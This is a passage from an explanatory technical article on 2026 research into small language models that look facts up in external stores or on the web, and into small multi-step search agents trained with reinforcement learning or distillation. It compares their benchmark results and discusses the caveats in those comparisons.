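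| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin, 382M | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| LMLM, 382M | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

LMLM came within about two points of Llama 2 7B, a model 18 times its size, on the first two tests and easily beat it on rare subjects. But Llama 2 7B had no documents, and the researchers influenced when LMLM searched. They forced a lookup at the missing word on T-REx and raised the probability of the lookup markers on FActScore. The results are therefore better evidence that LMLM generates the right queries than that it searches at the right times.

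LMLM beat ordinary retrieval on two of three benchmarks. It won by 3.8 points on FActScore and 14.5 on PopQA. On T-REx, an LMLM with 355 million parameters scored 58.7%, while GPT-2 of the same size scored 75.8% when given four Wikipedia passages, which often contain nearly the same sentence as the test item. The comparison probably favours LMLM, because retrieval was tested with OpenAI's off-the-shelf GPT-2. Without documents, that model scored 28.4% on T-REx, while the baseline model matched to LMLM scored 44.9%. The matched baseline might have done better with the passages as well.

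Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of annotated facts that they moved to the database, starting with those that were hardest for the ordinary model to learn. FActScore kept rising as the share increased to 100%, and language understanding held steady. For facts that fit into triples, they found no point at which it was better to leave the rest in the weights.

### Co-LMLM and its wordless queries

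Many facts do not fit into triples, and a search by entity and relation can fail if the model words the relation differently from the database. The model in *Co-LMLM*, from largely the same group, therefore stores short pieces of text of any kind and searches for them without writing a query.

When the model outputs the marker that opens a lookup, a program uses the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers its last layer has computed at that point, as the query. The program finds the most similar vector in the index and inserts the text stored with it, and the model then continues. If no vector is similar enough, the model continues without added text.

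Hidden states do not work as search queries by default, so training needs a second loss. For each marked fact, an annotator model writes a question that the fact answers. Let $f_i$ be the hidden state at the marker for fact $i$ in the document, and $q_i$ the hidden state at the end of its question, both scaled to length 1. For a batch of $B$ facts, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{1}{2B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \left[ \log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot q_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(f_i \cdot q_k/\tau)} + \log \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot f_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(q_i \cdot f_k/\tau)} \right]$$

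Each fraction is the share of the total similarity that goes to the correct partner, and the loss is low when that share is close to 1. The setting $\tau$, here 0.07, controls how much small differences count. Suppose a batch has two questions, and a fact's dot product is 0.6 with its own question and 0.5 with the other. The first fraction is then 81%, and it rises to 99.7% if training raises the 0.6 to 0.9. The total loss is the masked loss plus a quarter of the contrastive loss.

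A hidden state can reflect everything the model has read so far, and it takes only one extra step to produce. For comparison, the developers trained a version that writes its query in words. That version took 28.6 milliseconds to form a query, compared with 2.2 for the version that uses a hidden state. It scored 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult short questions, while the hidden-state version scored 21.7%.

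The table shows results for models with 360 million parameters, trained on 90 billion tokens of web text. The store held 240 million pieces of text from Wikipedia.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin, closed-book | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Twin with RAG | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
| Co-LMLM, store switched off | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 33.3% |
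| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM, forced lookup | 43.3% | 53.3% | 27.6% | 59.3% |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |

The tiny model's 21.7% is above Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and about level with GPT-4o mini's on the public leaderboard for this test. The test measures what models know without tools, but the tiny model could look facts up, an advantage LMLM also had over Llama 2 7B.

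The twin with RAG is a fairer comparison. It beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and T-REx but lost on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified. RAG searches for every question, while Co-LMLM has to decide whether to. When the developers forced a lookup before each answer, Co-LMLM narrowly beat the twin on TriviaQA as well. The largest gain from forced lookups was 9.3 points, for a smaller model with 135 million parameters on T-REx. On PopQA, forced lookups corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

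Most remaining errors came from the search. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, the model got 45 wrong. In 32 of these it retrieved the wrong text, in 12 it didn't look the fact up, and in one it retrieved the answer but didn't use it. When asked who directed *The Photo*, for example, it retrieved a cinematographer's name and then a description of a photography magazine. Some questions were also ambiguous. At least five books, for example, are titled *Rage*. The model almost never had the reading failures that Pandey found in small models, probably because the returned text is only a few words long and the model was trained throughout to copy it.

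### QueryLM and ordinary web search

LMLM and Co-LMLM each depend on a store built for them. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) introduces QueryLM, which writes queries in ordinary words so that it can use any search engine.

A large model, GLM-5.2, first added searches to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. It read the whole article to choose where to search, but wrote each query from the preceding text alone, so that the query was less likely to contain the answer. A smaller model trained on these examples then annotated the full training collections. For each query, BM25 searched Sphere, a collection of 134 million web documents, and a program kept the sentences that shared the most words with the query. The program dropped a lookup if the result shared too few words with the text that followed. The returned text was again excluded from the loss.

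The search results used in training are as messy as real ones, and this seems to help. Ponkshe and colleagues trained one version on summaries that always contained the missing fact. That version became better at predicting text that came with such summaries, but it answered fewer questions correctly with real search results (9.7% instead of 12.2% on single-fact questions).

They trained the main models on educational web pages and trained a baseline of the same design for each. Inserted lookups use training compute, so they trained each baseline on more ordinary text to equalise compute. They then fine-tuned both models in two ways, once with a standard assistant mixture that includes some search examples and once with a mixture that has a larger share of them. The table gives average accuracy on eight question sets with live search through Tavily.

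| Size | Before fine-tuning: baseline → QueryLM | Standard fine-tuning | Search-heavy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 7.5% → 24.8% | 16.5% → 22.2% | 22.4% → 26.2% |
| 1.4B | 18.6% → 30.3% | 20.4% → 27.8% | 33.1% → 36.0% |
| 3.3B | 23.9% → 32.0% | 27.5% → 33.7% | 36.9% → 39.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the baselines received QueryLM's queries and search results, so they had the same information. But they had never seen the format in training and could learn it only from four examples in the prompt. The large gaps in the first column are therefore partly due to QueryLM's training on the format. After fine-tuning, each model wrote its own queries, and QueryLM still led, but by less.

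The 1.4B QueryLM also does well against the 3.3B baseline. It leads by 6.4 points before fine-tuning and is about level afterwards, at 27.8% to 27.5% and 36.0% to 36.9%. Ponkshe and colleagues call this baseline compute-matched, but they matched it to the 3.3B QueryLM. The baseline used about five times as much training compute as the 1.4B QueryLM, so the smaller model's result is more impressive than it would be in a compute-matched comparison.

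### Three search sources

Ponkshe and colleagues also changed the source without retraining the models. In this test every model could search only once per question, and an answer counted if it contained the reference answer. These are the results for the 3.3B models:

| Source | Baseline, before fine-tuning | QueryLM, before | Baseline, after search-heavy fine-tuning | QueryLM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
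| None (closed-book) | 16.7% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 15.5% | 22.0% | 28.4% | 27.5% |
| Sphere, BM25 | 18.3% | 25.5% | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| Live search (Tavily) | 23.9% | 32.0% | 36.8% | 36.9% |

Switching from Wikipedia to live search added about 10 points to QueryLM's score before fine-tuning, far more than increasing its size from 1.4 to 3.3 billion parameters did. Co-LMLM can't switch, because its index contains its own hidden states. If a developer fine-tunes the model, the hidden states change and may no longer match the index, a problem that *Co-LMLM* leaves open. Its wordless queries also had no clear advantage over worded ones when both systems searched similar text. Ponkshe and colleagues measured an average of 19.8% for a 400M QueryLM with BM25 and 19.1% for Co-LMLM.

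The last two columns weaken the case for QueryLM at the largest size. After search-heavy fine-tuning, the 3.3B baseline did as well as QueryLM with every source. QueryLM's 2.5-point lead in the earlier table came from a test that scored answers more flexibly and allowed a second search for questions that need several facts. QueryLM made better use of that second search. When Ponkshe and colleagues gave both fine-tuned models the same queries, written by a stronger model, the 3.3B baseline scored higher. At 400M and 1.4B, QueryLM kept its lead in both tests. Learning to search from the start therefore seems to help the smallest models most, while larger ones can catch up during fine-tuning.

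### Altered evidence

Better scores with search could come from better queries or from more attention to the results. To test attention separately, Ponkshe and colleagues took 1,000 facts from the training documents and had another model rewrite the evidence so that it supported a false value. A passage might give Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879. They then compared the probabilities of the true and false values.

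After search-heavy fine-tuning, the 1.4B QueryLM responded more strongly than the baseline to the evidence it was given, whether genuine or altered. Altered evidence made the false value about 4.3 times as probable as the true one for QueryLM and 2.3 times for the baseline. With genuine evidence, the true value was 2.3 times as probable as the false one for QueryLM and 1.4 times for the baseline.

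The placement of the evidence explains some of this. Before fine-tuning, when the evidence was at the start of the input instead of just before the fact, the baselines responded to it about as strongly as QueryLM did. Ponkshe and colleagues do not report this check for the fine-tuned models.

A stronger response to a retrieved page helps when the page is current and hurts when it is outdated or planted. On FreshQA, which includes many changing facts, QueryLM and the baselines scored about the same at every size after search-heavy fine-tuning, for example 26.2% and 27.2% at 1.4B. Training on lookups has therefore not yet produced measurably more current answers than teaching search later. The benefit and harm may have cancelled out, or the searches may have missed the right pages.

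### What remains in the weights

Switching off the lookups gives a rough measure of how much the models have memorised. Co-LMLM's drop from 21.7% to 0.5% on SimpleQA Verified is weak evidence that its facts have moved to the store, because its twin, trained on the same text in the ordinary way, also memorised few of the answers and scored only 1.3% closed-book. TriviaQA and T-REx are more informative. Co-LMLM without its store scored 9.2% and 33.3% on them, while the twin scored 18.6% and 50.5%. LMLM without its database also did worse than its own twin on T-REx, scoring 38.5% to the twin's 52.0%.

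Even these differences are hard to interpret. Blocking the lookup markers creates a situation that was absent from training, which may be enough to make the model do badly. Guessing can also raise a model's score, since "an Indian ..." narrows the options whatever the model knows about the person. On FActScore, contrary to these differences, Co-LMLM without its store scored 16.2%, above its twin's 11.9%. The method clearly reduces memorisation, but the model still retains a good deal of knowledge.

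QueryLM's weights probably lost much less. Its search results come from a separate collection and often lack the exact fact, so memorising that fact still lowers the training loss. In closed-book tests before fine-tuning, the 3.3B model scored only 2.1 points below its baseline, even though the baseline had processed 56% more ordinary text, including repeats. The large fall to 5.0% came during fine-tuning, which lasted only 33 updates. Such a short run is unlikely to have erased the facts, and more likely taught the model to wait for search results before answering.

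### Deleting facts from a store

If a fact exists only in the store, a developer can remove it by deleting an entry. Researchers test this with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions each. The model must forget 5% of this material without losing the rest, and should then behave like a model that never saw the deleted part. A statistical test compares the two models, and a p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. A separate utility score measures performance on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

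| Model | p-value | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Target, never trained on the deleted facts | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary model before deletion | about 0 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary model after NPO | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| LMLM training on Llama 3.2 1B, entries deleted | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| LMLM 382M, entries deleted | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains a model away from the unwanted answers. It passed the test but reduced the model's utility by a quarter. Zhao and colleagues instead deleted database entries, which required no further training and did not itself reduce utility. They caution that parts of the utility score are not directly comparable between methods. The ordinary models in the table are Llama 3.2 1B, so the 382M model's low utility mostly reflects a weaker starting point. *Co-LMLM* reports the same success with its own store.

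The Llama result also suggests that developers can apply the method to a finished model, as long as the facts are new to it. Zhao and colleagues first taught the Llama model the lookup format on annotated Wikipedia text, then trained it on the fictional authors with the masked loss.

Real facts are harder to delete than fictional ones. Zhao and colleagues could assume that the database held everything in TOFU, but annotators working on real text overlook some facts. The model is then trained to predict those facts like any other text. In a check of Co-LMLM's annotations, the annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts. Co-LMLM also stores a separate entry for each mention of a fact, so removing Bernardo Silva's old club would mean finding every marked sentence that names it. This is possible because each entry is readable and linked to its source document, but it would take time.

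### Memory layers inside the network

Several other designs keep a model's memory inside the network. A memory layer contains a large table of learned vectors. For each token, the network picks the few entries that best match its hidden state and adds them to its calculation, so the table can grow without much more computation per token. Other designs look entries up by the input tokens themselves. The model learns these entries in ordinary training, so it needs repeated exposure to a fact to store it, and the entries are lists of numbers that people can't read. According to *Co-LMLM*, such memories can make a model more factual, but developers can't inspect or edit them directly. MemSinks, a 2025 method by Ghosal and colleagues, partly addresses this by confining memorised text to particular neurons, which makes the text easier to remove, though it is still stored in the model. Like ordinary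 weights, all of these designs need more training to update a fact.

The web-trained versions of QueryLM contain tables of this general kind, with one learned vector for each vocabulary token in every second layer. Ponkshe and colleagues leave these vectors out of the model sizes they quote. With the vectors included, the 400M model has 842 million parameters, the 1.4B model 2.6 billion and the 3.3B model 5.5 billion. The baselines have the same tables, so comparisons with them at equal size are fair. Comparisons with other small models favour QueryLM, at least in terms of the memory it needs.

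### General ability and scale

These models lose little or nothing on tests of general ability, which cover common sense, plausible continuations of a text and school science. The web-trained Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and its twin 55.0%, while the Wikipedia-trained version was 1.2 points behind its twin. The largest QueryLM lost more, scoring 53.5% against the baseline's 56.0% before fine-tuning and 54.2% against 56.4% after standard fine-tuning.

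A lighter version of QueryLM avoided most of this loss. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the two most useful lookups in each document and trained another 3.3B model with the same compute. After standard fine-tuning, this model averaged 56.2% on the general tests, level with the baseline, and answered 32.5% of the factual questions correctly, five points more than the baseline. A model may therefore need only occasional lookups in its training text to learn to look facts up.

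None of these tests requires long reasoning, and models this small with so little training would probably fail one that did. The separation claim has therefore been only partly tested. The projects show that small models can store fewer facts without losing their language ability, but it is still unknown whether they also keep their ability to reason.

Co-LMLM was trained on only 90 billion tokens, while SmolLM2 360M, an off-the-shelf model of the same design, was trained on 4 trillion. SmolLM2 averaged 61.4% on the general tests. With RAG it scored 52.2% on TriviaQA, above every version of Co-LMLM, although Co-LMLM did better on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified. Someone who needs a model of this size now may be better off with ordinary retrieval, and nobody has tested whether the advantages of learning to look facts up from the start would remain after training on trillions of tokens.

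The choice of tests also favours stores built from Wikipedia. PopQA derives its questions from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and T-REx uses Wikipedia sentences. When Co-LMLM was tested on predicting general web pages, it did poorly with the Wikipedia store and much better with a store of 2.2 billion entries from web text and Wikipedia.

### The cost of annotation and storage

Each collection needs annotating only once, but this takes a lot of computation, which Ponkshe and colleagues leave out of their compute totals. Their annotator is Gemma 4 E4B. If it uses about 4 billion parameters per token, as its name suggests, a single pass over the 65 billion tokens of web text takes about a fifth of the computation used to train the 3.3B model. Writing the queries and running the searches take more computation still. The inserted lookups also lengthen the training text by 56%.

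Cheap annotators also make mistakes. In the check of Co-LMLM's annotations, 76% were fully correct. The most common error was marking something that wasn't a fact worth looking up, which teaches the model to search at the wrong moments. Occasionally a question revealed a later fact, which teaches the model to store that fact in its weights.

Co-LMLM's store takes much more space than its weights. Its 360 million parameters take 0.7 GB at 16 bits each. The compressed index uses 240 bytes per entry, assuming the usual one byte for each piece of a vector, so 240 million entries need about 58 GB, not counting the text. Even with stronger compression, the store of 2.2 billion entries needs about 211 GB. A phone could run the model but could not hold the store. QueryLM can use a search company's index instead, but that requires a fee and a network connection.

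## Small models that search in several steps

Some questions need several searches, because the words for the second search come from the results of the first. Thede and colleagues found that a single search often misses one of the facts needed to answer such questions. A search agent can read the first results and then write a better query. In 2026, several groups trained agents with 4 billion parameters to continue this process for 100 steps or more, and some of the agents' scores are close to those of much larger models with the same kinds of tools.

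### One question, step by step

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ABSeeker*, give an example of a hard question. It describes a brand through four conditions, and the answer is the skincare brand CeraVe. To confirm the answer, an agent has to establish, among other things, that ceramides are the clinically supported ingredient, that L'Oréal bought the brand, and that L'Oréal's founder, Eugène Schueller, graduated in 1904. A successful run might go like this:

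1. **Plan:** The model splits the question into its conditions and starts with one that looks easy to search for, such as the founder's graduation.
2. **Query:** It searches for company founders who graduated in 1904, and the harness returns a list of links with short excerpts.
3. **Open a page:** It opens a biography of Schueller.
4. **Note the evidence:** It writes down that Schueller founded L'Oréal, so the brand may be one that L'Oréal bought.
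5. **Query again:** It searches for skincare brands that L'Oréal has bought, together with the ingredient.
6. **Answer:** It checks CeraVe against the remaining conditions and gives the name.

The run that Lu and colleagues describe went less well. The agent found the ceramides and linked them to CeraVe at step 22, and confirmed both the purchase and Schueller's graduation at step 35. Although it had found and read this evidence, it dropped CeraVe at step 56 and went back to a wrong candidate, which led to a wrong answer at step 64.

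Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, write the history of such a run after $t$ steps as

$$H_t = (x, z_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, z_t, a_t, o_t)$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ is a piece of the model's reasoning, $a$ is an action and $o$ is the text that the harness returns. At each step the model reads the history and writes the next $z$ and $a$. Their agent has two actions. A search returns links and excerpts, and opening a page returns a summary of it that focuses on what the agent wants to know.

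Other agents read the pages themselves. DR-Tulu2-4B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on 1 December 2026, has a search tool and a simple terminal for web pages. According to Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2*, the terminal accepts commands such as `grep`, which finds lines containing a given word, and `head`, which shows only the beginning of a text.

### Managing a long history

The history grows with every step and can soon fill the context window. The documents in BrowseComp-Plus average over 5,000 words, or roughly 6,500 tokens, so a window of 128,000 tokens has room for fewer than 20 of them. DR-Tulu2-4B has a window of this size and can make up to 150 tool calls per question. If it makes all 150, the reasoning, command and result for each call must average no more than about 850 tokens. Commands that return only a few lines of a page are therefore very useful.

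The harness can also shorten the history, which developers call context management. The simplest method is to discard everything. In ABSeeker, an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B, the harness deletes the history once it reaches 256,000 tokens and lets the agent continue with a fresh context, up to five times. The agent loses all the pages it has read, but also its mistakes. Deleting the history raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, from 37.3% to 55.3%, and on a Chinese counterpart from 39.1% to 52.9%.

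The 18-point gain on BrowseComp is about twice the 8.8-point gap between the finished agent and a version with only standard training on examples. Part of the gain probably comes from the additional attempts, since an agent that has used its whole context window on a wrong candidate would otherwise fail.

When LiteResearcher-4B's window of 64,000 tokens is full, a separate model compresses each earlier step into one sentence. These summaries still show which searches the agent has tried, but they may omit a date or name that seemed unimportant at the time. In *T-Search*, the agent itself selects which passages to save before the next round of searching.

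Using a separate model to summarise pages can also make it unclear how much of the work the small model does. The agent Tongyi DeepResearch uses one, as WATTBA's *Nagebootst internet kan het trainen van AI-onderzoeksagents veel goedkoper maken* (2026) points out, while DR-Tulu2-4B does not. If the summarising model is larger than the agent, a device that can run the agent may not be able to run the whole system.

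### Reinforcement learning from the final answer

Developers can train an agent to imitate good runs, but someone has to produce those runs first. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. The model attempts each question, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Search-R1, by Jin and colleagues, is an influential early example from 2025. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and let them search Wikipedia several times per question. The models received no examples of good searches. The main reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The 7B model's score on HotpotQA rose from 29.9% with ordinary retrieval to 43.3%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was not used in training, it rose from 23.5% to 38.2%.

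Many later agents use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of two algorithms that Jin and colleagues tried. The model makes $K$ attempts at the same question, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $R_i$. Its advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

Suppose that two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

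$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_i\big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the current weights, divided by its probability when the model generated it. Raising $\rho_i$ increases the objective for right attempts and lowers it for wrong ones. Clipping stops the objective from increasing further once a right attempt's $\rho_i$ rises above $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ or a wrong one's falls below $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$, so a few attempts can't change the model too much at once.

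An attempt also contains the text of search results, which the model did not write. Jin and colleagues exclude this text from the loss, much as Zhao and colleagues exclude the returned values when they train LMLM. Otherwise, training would also push the model to predict web pages that happened to appear in successful attempts. The 7B model averaged 43.1% on seven question sets with the exclusion and 34.3% without it.

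If all the attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. Qu and colleagues therefore test each question with eight attempts before each stage of training and keep it only if between one and seven are right. If the model has a chance $p$ of succeeding on each attempt, a question passes this filter with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

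which is 83% for $p = 0.2$ but only 8% for $p = 0.01$. A small model that almost never succeeds thus wastes most of its attempts. This is one reason to start with some training on examples, as Qu and colleagues did to teach their model how to search and open pages.

### Scoring the steps of a run

A reward for the final answer treats all the steps of a run alike. In the CeraVe run, it would discourage the two steps that found the right evidence as much as the step that discarded it. Lu and colleagues instead score each step. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, receives the question and its answer, searches the web for the clues that connect them, and uses these clues to judge each step of the small model's attempts. Each step starts with 1 point, and its score must stay between 0 and 2.

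| What the step does | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds or confirms a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Gives the right final answer | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |

Step 22 of the CeraVe run scores 1.8. Step 35 confirms two clues, which would give it 2.6, but the maximum is 2. Step 56 scores 0.2, and the wrong final answer scores 0.

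Lu and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-4B on 8,500 example runs, 3,000 of which had ended in a wrong answer. A step with score $r$ had the weight

$$w(r) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-2(r-1)}}$$

in the loss. An ordinary step has a weight of 1, while a step like number 22 has 1.66 and one like number 56 has 0.34. In the second stage, reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, they used the step scores as rewards. A step also received a quarter of the credit of the step after it, a sixteenth of the next one's, and so on, so a search could benefit from the page it led to.

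Without context management, standard training on the examples gave a BrowseComp score of 28.5%, and weighting the steps raised this to 30.8%. From there, ordinary GRPO reached 33.5%, and GRPO with step scores reached 37.3%. Scoring the steps helps, but the method needs a larger model to judge them. It also assumes that the known answer leads back to a clear chain of clues, which is true of puzzle-like questions but less so of open-ended research.

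### What BrowseComp tests

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions. The writers usually started from a fact and worked backwards to a question with several indirect conditions. One example is to find a paper published at the EMNLP conference between 2018 and 2023 whose first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. Anyone who has the title can check it in a few minutes, but going through all the candidates would take days. When OpenAI had people try the questions without AI, they solved about 29% and gave up on most of the others after two hours.

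BrowseComp mainly tests persistence and the ability to use clues well. It contains few of the everyday lookups that a small model might do most often. Models can also answer some of its questions from memory, a problem the next section covers.

Training on simpler questions does not prepare a model for this kind of search. On BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed set of documents, a Search-R1 model with 32 billion parameters answered only 3.86% correctly using BM25. On the original BrowseComp, results for small agents now cover a wide range:

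| Agent | Starting model | Training | Context at test time | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteResearcher-4B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 64,000 tokens, old steps summarised | 27.5% |
| ABSeeker-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Examples, then reinforcement learning, both with step scores | No context management | 37.3% |
| ABSeeker-4B | Same | Same | 256,000 tokens, history discarded up to five times | 55.3% |
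| DR-Tulu2-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Reinforcement learning only | 128,000 tokens | 44.6% |
| FORT-Searcher-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Examples only | With context management | 74.4% |

Two other 4B agents in the comparison by Lu and colleagues did worse than ABSeeker without context management. DR-Venus scored 29.1% and AgentCPM-Explore 24.1%.

### Why these scores do not form a ranking

FORT-Searcher's lead in the table probably comes partly from a harness and test settings much more favourable than ABSeeker's, not only from its training. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested Qwen3.5-4B without their training, and it scored 53.2% with context management. That is only about two points less than ABSeeker, which is the same model after two rounds of specialised training. The small gap probably doesn't mean that ABSeeker's training achieved almost nothing, since Lu and colleagues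 measured clear gains within their own harness.

Scores can differ for several reasons that have little to do with the model:

- A harness may allow more tool calls or more restarts.
- The search engine may find better pages, and some pages may refuse to load.
- A separate model may summarise the pages.
- Developers may test only some of the questions. Qu and colleagues used a random sample of 400, so chance alone could shift their score by about 4 points in either direction.
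- Another language model usually decides whether an answer matches the reference, and such judges can be more or less strict.

The ranking of agents can also change with the test. Lu and colleagues report that ABSeeker with context management scored higher on BrowseComp than Tongyi DeepResearch, which has 30 billion parameters and scored 43.4% without context management. But in the tests of DR-Tulu2-4B, which included ABSeeker, Tongyi DeepResearch had the highest average over ten benchmarks among the earlier open agents.

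Comparisons within one harness are much more reliable than comparisons across harnesses. In one such comparison, FORT-Searcher's training raised the 4B model's score by 21.2 points on BrowseComp and by 34.3 points on its Chinese counterpart.

### Learning from a larger agent's searches

FORT-Searcher uses distillation without reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, search for the answers to synthetic questions, then trained smaller models to imitate its runs.

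| Model | BrowseComp before → after | Average of four benchmarks before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.2% → 74.4% | 56.2% → 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.4% → 75.2% | 62.5% → 74.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62.9% → 83.3% | 67.8% → 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the teacher | 84.4% | 83.2% |

After training, the 4B model was within a point of the 9B model on BrowseComp, and the 35B model nearly matched its teacher. Context management accounts for part of the scores after training, but even without it, training raised BrowseComp scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points, depending on the model.

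Deng and colleagues put much of their effort into the questions. A synthetic question can have many conditions and still be easy if one of them gives the answer away. For instance, a search for an exact year together with a rare name may lead straight to the right page, and the agent then gets no practice in combining clues. They looked for four kinds of shortcut:

- One page confirms several conditions at once.
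- A single condition fits almost nothing but the answer.
- The question contains exact names or numbers that the agent can search for immediately.
- The model already knows the answer.

To avoid these shortcuts, they chose obscure subjects, preferably without an English Wikipedia page, and took facts from different kinds of sources. They replaced names with descriptions such as "the artist" and exact values with vaguer ones, so that 1863 became "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong search agent then tried to answer each draft question. If the agent found the answer too easily, the system made the question harder, and if the agent failed, the system looked for ambiguous or overly vague conditions.

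The number of searches in a run is a poor guide to how much searching a question requires. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made about 50 searches in a successful run on questions from OpenSeeker, an existing collection, but the answer appeared on average by the second or third round. In 20% of the successful runs, the model named the answer before any search result contained it. ABSeeker learned from OpenSeeker runs, so better questions might have improved it.

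Deng and colleagues tested this idea by training the same model on four sets of 3,000 runs. With existing questions, raising the average from 30 searches per run to 100 improved the BrowseComp score from 55.7% to 60.7%. Their own questions, which removed shortcuts, raised the score to 63.9% with the same average number of searches.

### Practising on a simulated web

Reinforcement learning needs far more searches than distillation, because the model makes many attempts of its own. The first *DR Tulu* (2025) started from Qwen3-8B and learned from examples before reinforcement learning. It could search Google and scientific papers, and open web pages. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, search fees alone came to about $5,000 per training run. A run can generate around 10 million queries, and a search company's limit on queries per second can leave expensive graphics cards idle.

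For the second version, Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, built a system called DR-Anything that creates both the training questions and a local copy of the part of the web they require. It works in three steps:

1. A research agent explores a collection of documents, starting from as few as 100 names, facts or user queries. It writes questions based on what it finds, along with criteria for grading the answers.
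2. The system predicts which queries an agent would try for each question and runs them once on the real web. As WATTBA reports, it saves the top ten results for each query, including irrelevant pages.
3. The system adds these pages to a local index. All searches during training use this index, which ranks pages with BM25.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B this way on general web questions, then on science and finance, without examples from a larger model. Average performance kept improving as they added subjects, including on benchmarks outside those subjects.

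To find out whether practice on a local index carries over to real searching, they trained one version of the model in simulation and another on the live web, then tested both on the live web:

| Training | Average accuracy on three benchmarks | Search fees | Average wait for searches per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | – | – |
| Live web | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
| Simulation | 38.2% | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

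Training in simulation was at least as good. The 2.8-point lead is so small that it may not replicate, but there is no sign of the loss that earlier researchers found when they moved agents from local search to the web.

The earlier local collections were probably too unlike the web. Many researchers used a copy of Wikipedia, where almost every page is clean, well organised and about one subject. An agent trained on it never has to deal with shops, forums, copied articles or pages that only seem relevant. Others used millions of general web pages, but a random collection may lack the pages an agent is looking for, so that a good query goes unrewarded. DR-Anything collects pages by running likely queries, so the search results in training resemble those on the live web. When Chen and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the documents, adding the collected web pages gave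 better results than training on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, which supports this explanation. Similarly, messy search results had worked better than clean summaries for QueryLM.

LiteResearcher uses the same approach on a larger scale. Qu and colleagues generated questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles and deleted those articles from the collection, so the agent had to find the answers elsewhere. They also added related pages from the live web, and the collection grew to about 32 million pages. The agent made 73.2 million tool calls during training. A local search took about 0.15 seconds, roughly a tenth as long as an online search.

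### Why a weaker retriever helped

Chen and colleagues also compared retrievers during training. The agent trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and scored higher on the live web than the agent trained with a strong dense retriever.

The way GRPO scores runs may explain this. If the retriever finds the right page at the first attempt, runs with one or two searches earn the full reward, so training doesn't reward the model for learning to recover from a failed search. With a weaker retriever, runs that give up early usually end in a wrong answer and get a negative advantage. The successful runs are more often those in which the model rewords its query or tries a different clue. These habits are useful on the live web, where searches often fail.

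Tavily, a company that sells search to AI developers, describes the same mechanism but also warns that if searches rarely find anything useful, a model may learn the opposite, that searching is pointless. Tavily has a commercial interest in recommending good search results, but its warning is consistent with how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The best retriever for training therefore probably fails often but not always. A good retriever is still an advantage when people use the finished agent.

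### Large models with the same tools

The comparison is fairer when the large models can also search, and the developers of all four agents report scores for this setup. For each small agent, the table shows one large model that scored at a similar level and the best large model in the comparison.

| Small agent | Test | Score | Large model at a similar level | Best large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
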